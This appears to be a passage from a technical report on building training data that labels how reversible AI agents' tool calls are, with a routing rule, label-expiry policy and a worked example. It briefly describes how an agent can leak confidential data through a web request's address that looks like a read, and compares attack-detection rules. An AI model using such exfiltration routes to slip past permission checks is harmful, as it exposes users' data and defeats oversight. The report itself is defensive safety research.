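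| Change a calendar, project board or shared folder | A disposable account, or a replica that reproduces recorded undo attempts | How the other people who use it respond to notifications |
| Delete something at a cloud provider | A disposable account with the same plan and permissions | Whether the provider will change its rules, and whether its staff would help |
| Charge or refund a customer | The provider's test mode, with fees and delays taken from its documentation | Whether the bank completes the refund, and what the delay costs the customer |
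| Submit a form to a public body | A recording proxy | Whether anyone acts on it, and whether a correction would reach them |

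## Building a training set from observed outcomes

A tested label is useful for training only if its dataset entry describes the whole test, including the conditions, because the label can change with them. For example, `delete_customer(4812)` is R1 at the first of the four invented companies and has a higher class at the other three.

### What each record contains

A tester might record the deletion at the first company as follows.

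| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A test copy in which customer 4812 exists and has two open orders |
| Call and arguments | `delete_customer(4812)` |
| Earlier calls in the session | The agent read the customer's record |
| Recovery procedures | The recycle bin's restore command, for 30 days; the nightly backup |
| Permissions | The agent's account can use the recycle bin; only an administrator can open the backup |
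| Observation boundary | All database tables, the application's files and attempted network connections |
| Result of the round-trip test | The agent's account restored the record, every table matched the snapshot, and the call attempted no outside connection |
| Number of runs | 20 successes in 20 runs, each from a different starting state |
| Snapshot check | Restored copies behaved like the original in all 20 runs |
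| Versions, settings and date | Customer software 8.2, recycle bin set to 30 days, tested on 2 December 2026 |
| Label and its source | R1 for 30 days after the deletion; observed |

The runs use different starting states because repeating a deterministic call from one snapshot adds no confidence.

The snapshot check is easy to leave out, but restored copies can agree with one another and still behave differently from the original run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* recommends that researchers who rerun agents from saved states measure and publish how closely the restored state matches the original. The paper discusses existing methods that rerun agents this way, and none of them reports this measurement.

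The boundary field records, for later users, which effects the test could not have detected. *Belayer* (2026) describes a system for recovering interrupted agent-training runs. The system saves the sandbox's files and running processes, but its guarantee similarly excludes setups where the agent can write to a remote service.

### What the model should see

A training example should contain only what an agent could know before making the call. If it included the test result, the model would learn to read the answer from a field that won't exist in deployment.

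But leaving out too much makes the label impossible to predict reliably. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which parts of a software system a code change would break. They point out that when two systems look the same to the model but react differently to a change, no amount of training can remove the resulting errors. In the example of the four companies, the labels are R1, R3, R4 and, on the stricter reading, R4 again. If all four are equally common, a model that is given only the call does best by always predicting R4, and it will be right half the time.

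The simplest remedy is to include the relevant settings in the example, such as "recycle bin: 30 days". The agent could also learn to look them up before deleting anything, since checking a setting is normally R0. But extra detail can make predictions worse. This happened when Su and colleagues added information about how components interact at run time, until the team doubled the amount of text the model could read.

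### Why labels expire

In the example record, the recycle bin's thirty days start when an agent deletes a customer. The label itself can become wrong at any time after the test, for instance if an administrator shortens that period to seven days.

Railway's change in May 2026 instead made deletions through the API easier to undo. In a dataset without dates, test results from before and after the change would appear contradictory.

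Waghmare and Sufi warn that records in their registry can become stale when tools or deployments change. They tie their published results to a specific version of the registry and list the software versions they tested. A training set needs this version information for every record so that its maintainer can find the records affected by an update.

A change in a tool's version, its backup settings or the agent's permissions should trigger a new test. Retesting takes little time at Caper's speed. Labels that depend on a remote provider should also have a fixed expiry date, because the provider can change its rules without telling anyone. If the maintainer can't retest everything at once, the low classes should come first, since an outdated R1 is more dangerous than an outdated R4. An expired record should count as unresolved until it is retested.

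Removing an expired record from the dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. This is another reason to include the settings in each example. A model that has learned to check how long the recycle bin keeps records can adapt when that period changes, unlike one that has learned that `delete_customer` is safe.

### A routing rule

A sandbox can settle some labels and not others, so the labeller needs a rule for deciding which method to use for each call:

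1. If all of the call's effects are inside the observation boundary, use the result of the round-trip test.
2. If the call has or attempts an effect outside the boundary, ask people to judge that effect. Show them the full request, which a recording proxy can capture.
3. If neither the test nor the people can settle the label, mark the call "unresolved, treat as irreversible".

A call with effects on both sides of the boundary gets the higher of the two classes.

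The labeller should choose the route from the trace, because an action's name may not show what it does. Waghmare and Sufi note that a database query beginning with `SELECT`, the usual word for reading data, can still run a function that changes something. An agent can also send confidential data to whoever runs a website by putting it in the address of a page request, which looks like a read.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that takes this into account. Once an agent has read any data in a session, the rule raises to R4 every later call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs, including 29 in which they could identify the action that carried out an attack. The rule would have triggered a permission prompt before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only separates reads from writes. Over 1,209 harmless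 runs, it would have added nine prompts to the simpler rule's 1,895. All 11 of the additional detections depended on treating web requests as a possible leak, so a labeller should send web requests down the outward route even though they look like reads. The record lists earlier calls in the session because a call's label can depend on them.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) divided the work similarly to label 2,947 agent steps for safety. Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps, and a language model labelled the rest. The rules used only the tool and the sensitivity of the files, so they could not detect whether an agent had removed confidential details from an email before sending it. People who label outward calls therefore need to see the content of those calls.

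The human part of the labelling could reasonably follow *DreamGuard* (2026). GPT-5.1 proposed which step in an unsafe run first caused a hazard, and two people reviewed the proposal independently, then resolved their disagreements. If the evidence didn't identify the step, *DreamGuard* kept the label for the whole run but left the run out of any measurement that depended on the exact step. Reviewers who see a model's proposal first may lean towards it, so for reversibility it would be safer to collect their answers before showing them the proposal.

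Observed labels also need checking, because a program can apply a bad rule consistently. *SEAL* (2026) used fixed rules to diagnose agents' failures from execution records. A person who couldn't see the results then diagnosed a sample of 60 and agreed with the rules on 57.

### Unknown calls

Waghmare and Sufi assign class R4 to any call that their classifier doesn't recognise and has no trusted hints about. An operator can lower a call's class for a particular environment by documenting the reason, but not while the call still counts as a disclosure.

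An agent following the routing rule would treat an unresolved call the same way under either approach, since neither lets it act alone. But if unknown calls and proven losses both get R4 in the dataset, nobody can later tell which labels rest on evidence. Kang and colleagues' scoring system has this problem. A call scores zero if it uses something up permanently, affects an outside system, or is past the time limit for undoing it, and the score alone doesn't show which of these applied.

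Keeping "unresolved" as a separate mark lets a tester return to those calls when a better replica or a new recovery procedure becomes available. The developer can also use unresolved calls to teach a model when to ask, with "ask" as the correct behaviour, but should leave them out when training a model to predict the class, because nobody knows the right answer. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, similarly marks a run as unresolved when safety evidence is missing and gives the agent no credit for it.

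### An example with 1,000 calls

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 calls, of which 600 are reads, 250 are local writes and 150 are outward calls. The numbers and the correct labels are invented. In practice, nobody would know the correct labels in advance.

All 600 reads are R0. Of the local writes, 230 pass the round-trip test with the agent's own permissions, and the other 20 need a person's permission. Of the outward calls, 110 are R4, including emails to customers and forms submitted to public bodies. Another 25 are payments that a refund can offset at a known cost, so they are R2. The last 15 only look up public information, such as the latest version of a package, and are R0.

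A naive pipeline runs every call with the network off and labels it by its state diff. It labels all 850 local calls correctly. Of the 150 outward calls, 120 fail to connect and leave no diff, so the pipeline labels them R0. The other 30 leave a local trace, such as a copy in a "sent" folder, which the tester removes, so the pipeline labels them R1. Both labels let an agent act without asking, but they are wrong for 135 of the 150 outward calls.

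The pipeline has found only 20 of the 155 calls that needed permission, even though 865 of its 1,000 labels are correct.

Collecting more calls doesn't correct the estimate for outward calls. From 250 local writes, the developer would estimate that 8% need permission, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. With 25,000 local writes, the margin shrinks to about 0.3 points. But 90% of outward calls need permission, and the pipeline's estimate is 0% however many it processes, because every blocked email produces the same misleading evidence, and a model trained on more of it would learn the mistake more thoroughly.

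Testing the trained model on held-out calls wouldn't reveal the problem either if the same pipeline had labelled them. A model that classified every email as harmless would get a perfect score on the held-out emails. The developer needs a test set in which people have labelled the outward calls, even if most of the training labels come from observation.

Under the routing rule, people label the 150 outward calls. Suppose they agree on correct labels for 130 (100 R4, 20 R2 and 10 R0) but can't agree on the other 20, which stay unresolved. If two people each spend four minutes per call, the 150 calls take 20 hours of work and all 1,000 would take 133, not counting time spent discussing disagreements.

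The developer could also skip the human work and label every outward call R4. Waghmare and Sufi's default would give the same labels if none of the tools were in the registry or had trusted hints.

| Result for the 150 outward calls | Naive pipeline | R4 for all | Routing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts without asking | 150 | 0 | 10 |
| The agent acts without asking when it needed permission | 135 | 0 | 0 |
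| The agent stops for permission unnecessarily | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| R2 calls with the correct label | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Annotation time | None | None | 20 hours |

Giving everything R4 prevents the same dangerous mistakes as the routing rule and requires no labelling. Here, 20 hours of human labelling would avoid ten unnecessary prompts and identify 20 payments that an agent could make within an agreed budget, which may not justify the time. If 100 of the 150 calls were harmless lookups, however, the default would add 100 unnecessary prompts, and human labels would be much more useful. A developer could label a small sample first to find out which situation applies.

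Human labels will also contain mistakes. If one in ten of the 130 settled labels were wrong, there would be 13 errors, some on calls that needed permission, but that is still far fewer than 135.

### Finding enough irreversible calls

Real logs contain fewer irreversible calls than this example. In Anthropic's study of agent use, Claude judged 0.8% of actions to be irreversible, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about eight.

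The proportion also varies between kinds of work. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined 596 failed runs by agents in simulated service tasks. After every step, a program checked whether the correct remaining actions could still produce the intended result. The result became unreachable in only 66 runs. The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. This test measures whether the agent can still reach its goal, not whether it can restore the earlier state, but it suggests that a dataset drawn mostly from online shops would contain few examples of irreversible calls.

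Choosing calls deliberately can help when the training set is small. Su and colleagues ran several alternative changes from the same restored state, so that differences in the outcome came from the changes. They also favoured changes where a simple dependency map seemed likely to be wrong. With 100 training records, this selection produced clearly better predictions than random selection, with an F1 score of 0.529 compared with 0.399. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and missed cases and false alarms lower it. By 360 records, agents trained on randomly selected changes did slightly better. For reversibility, a tester who can run only a few tests could start with the kinds of call for which earlier tests contradicted the judged label.

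### Reversibility in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, were teaching agents about reversibility well before today's tool-using models. *Leave no Trace* (2017), which Waghmare and Sufi cite as a precedent, trained agents to avoid states from which they could not reliably return.

In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues found a way to learn reversibility without labels. A classifier takes two states from recorded runs and estimates which came first. If a broken vase always appears after an intact one, the change is probably irreversible. If two states appear in either order about equally often, the agent can probably move between them.

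The method takes few resources, but it measures only what agents happened to do. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) point out in *Learning to Undo* that if an agent rarely goes back, the classifier can mistake a reversible step for an irreversible one. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) describe a case in *REVERSAL-BENCH* where the method fails completely. Once an object has fallen out of a robot's reach and come to rest, each moment looks exactly like the next, so the order of the moments contains no information about whether the robot is stuck.

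Sorstkins and colleagues use a more direct label. After an agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the program waits up to *K* steps. If the agent returns to *s* in that time, the label *y* is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The program keeps a running estimate, Φ, of how reversible each action is in each state:

Φ(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) Φ(*s*, *a*) + *α* *y*

The learning rate *α* determines how much one result counts. The agent's reward *r* then loses an amount that depends on how irreversible the action seems:

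*r*′ = *r* − *λ*(1 − Φ(*s*, *a*))

In one of the two test games, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. The game uses *K* = 2, *α* = 0.01 and *λ* = 0.6, and the estimate Φ starts at 0.1. A single return within two steps raises Φ to 0.109 and reduces the penalty from 0.54 to about 0.535, so Φ changes substantially only after many visits.

The full system reduced falls from 2.2 per game to 0.004, but the reduction came from its rollback, which puts the agent back where it was after a bad move, and not from the labels. Rollback alone reduced falls just as much, while the reversibility penalty alone raised them to 2.4. In the other game, about driving a taxi, the penalty alone also did slightly worse than ordinary learning.

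The rules of the cliff game may explain this. An agent that falls loses 100 points and returns to the starting square. If it fell from a square near the start, it can be back on that square in two moves, and the program then records the fall as reversible. The label is correct by its own definition, but it doesn't reflect the lost points. Labels for tool calls don't measure severity either.

### Labels from a reset oracle

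Shaik and Venkataraman apply something close to a round-trip test to simulated robots. Their "reset oracle" saves the simulator's complete state, searches for a way back to the range of normal starting states, and restores the saved state so the run can continue. What counts as a way back depends on the task. In a navigation task, for example, the oracle tests whether the robot can escape using its full power.

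They used it to label 44.9 million steps from 11 kinds of task in five physics simulators, and 28.3% of the steps were irreversible. They call the labels conservative and describe the result as a lower bound on irreversibility. It seems to be an upper bound instead, because the oracle labels a state irreversible when its search fails, and a search can miss a route that exists.

Training on such labels improved predictions of whether a robot could still recover. When Shaik and Venkataraman asked an existing vision-language model directly, it scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier trained on the same model's internal features scored above 0.95. But the classifiers did not transfer to very different kinds of robot task, so a model trained on file commands may also need separate examples for databases.

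Predicting irreversibility accurately didn't always prevent it. In a navigation task with a small trap, a safety system that steered the robot away from danger reduced the share of runs that ended in the trap from 63% to zero. In a task where a cube was already sliding towards the edge of a table, the system predicted the fall almost perfectly but couldn't prevent it. Tool-using agents have an advantage because they can usually stop and ask before they make a tool call.

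### Language models trained on reversibility

*PERMANENCE* (2026) is the closest existing example of training a language model on labels that depend on the environment. It simulates a file system, a Git repository and a database, and has the model predict how recoverable an action is before taking it. It uses its own scale, on which R5 means permanent loss and R4 means a copy survives somewhere.

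| Command | Gets R4 if | Gets R5 if |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf` on a folder | A backup exists | Git doesn't track the folder, there is no backup and the trash is off |
| `git push --force` | Another copy of the repository has the overwritten commits | No copy has them |
| `DROP TABLE` | Someone saved a snapshot earlier | There is no snapshot |

A model that learned only from the text of the command could not do well, since each command appears with both labels.

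The project trained a Llama 3.2 model for 1,200 episodes on a single T4, a modest graphics card. The model scored 0.69 higher than a scripted baseline, got all 24 valid held-out scenarios right and made no catastrophic mistakes. However, a perfect score on so few scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, and all 24 scenarios came from the same three simulators.

The labels also aren't fully observed, because the simulator assigns a level by checking which copies still exist and doesn't appear to run an undo and compare the result. As with any mock, the simulator's author has already decided when recovery works. *SafeAct-Env*, which sidd707 built for a hackathon, is another training environment with the same aim.

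As of early December 2026, there appears to be no larger published study of language-model agents trained on reversibility labels from executed calls. The nearest evidence comes from models that learn other consequences of actions. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its predicted next state resembles the actual one.

Su and colleagues come closer by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter coding model on 360 executed changes, each with a list of what it broke. On 40 new tasks in simulated systems, the average number of services left broken fell from 0.60 to 0.36. On real software libraries not seen in training, the model identified 50% of the affected components beforehand, up from 28%. They did not compare this with ordinary fine-tuning on similar material, so the recorded outcomes may not explain the whole gain. Still,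 a few hundred executed examples were enough to change how a small model behaved, which is encouraging for reversibility labels.

They also found that when checks took few resources, checking every component could work better than relying on the model's predictions. The same probably holds for reversibility. If an agent can try a file command in a sandbox first, as Caper does, it has less need to predict the result. Prediction matters more for emails and payments, which an agent can't try first, but a sandbox can't supply training labels for those calls.
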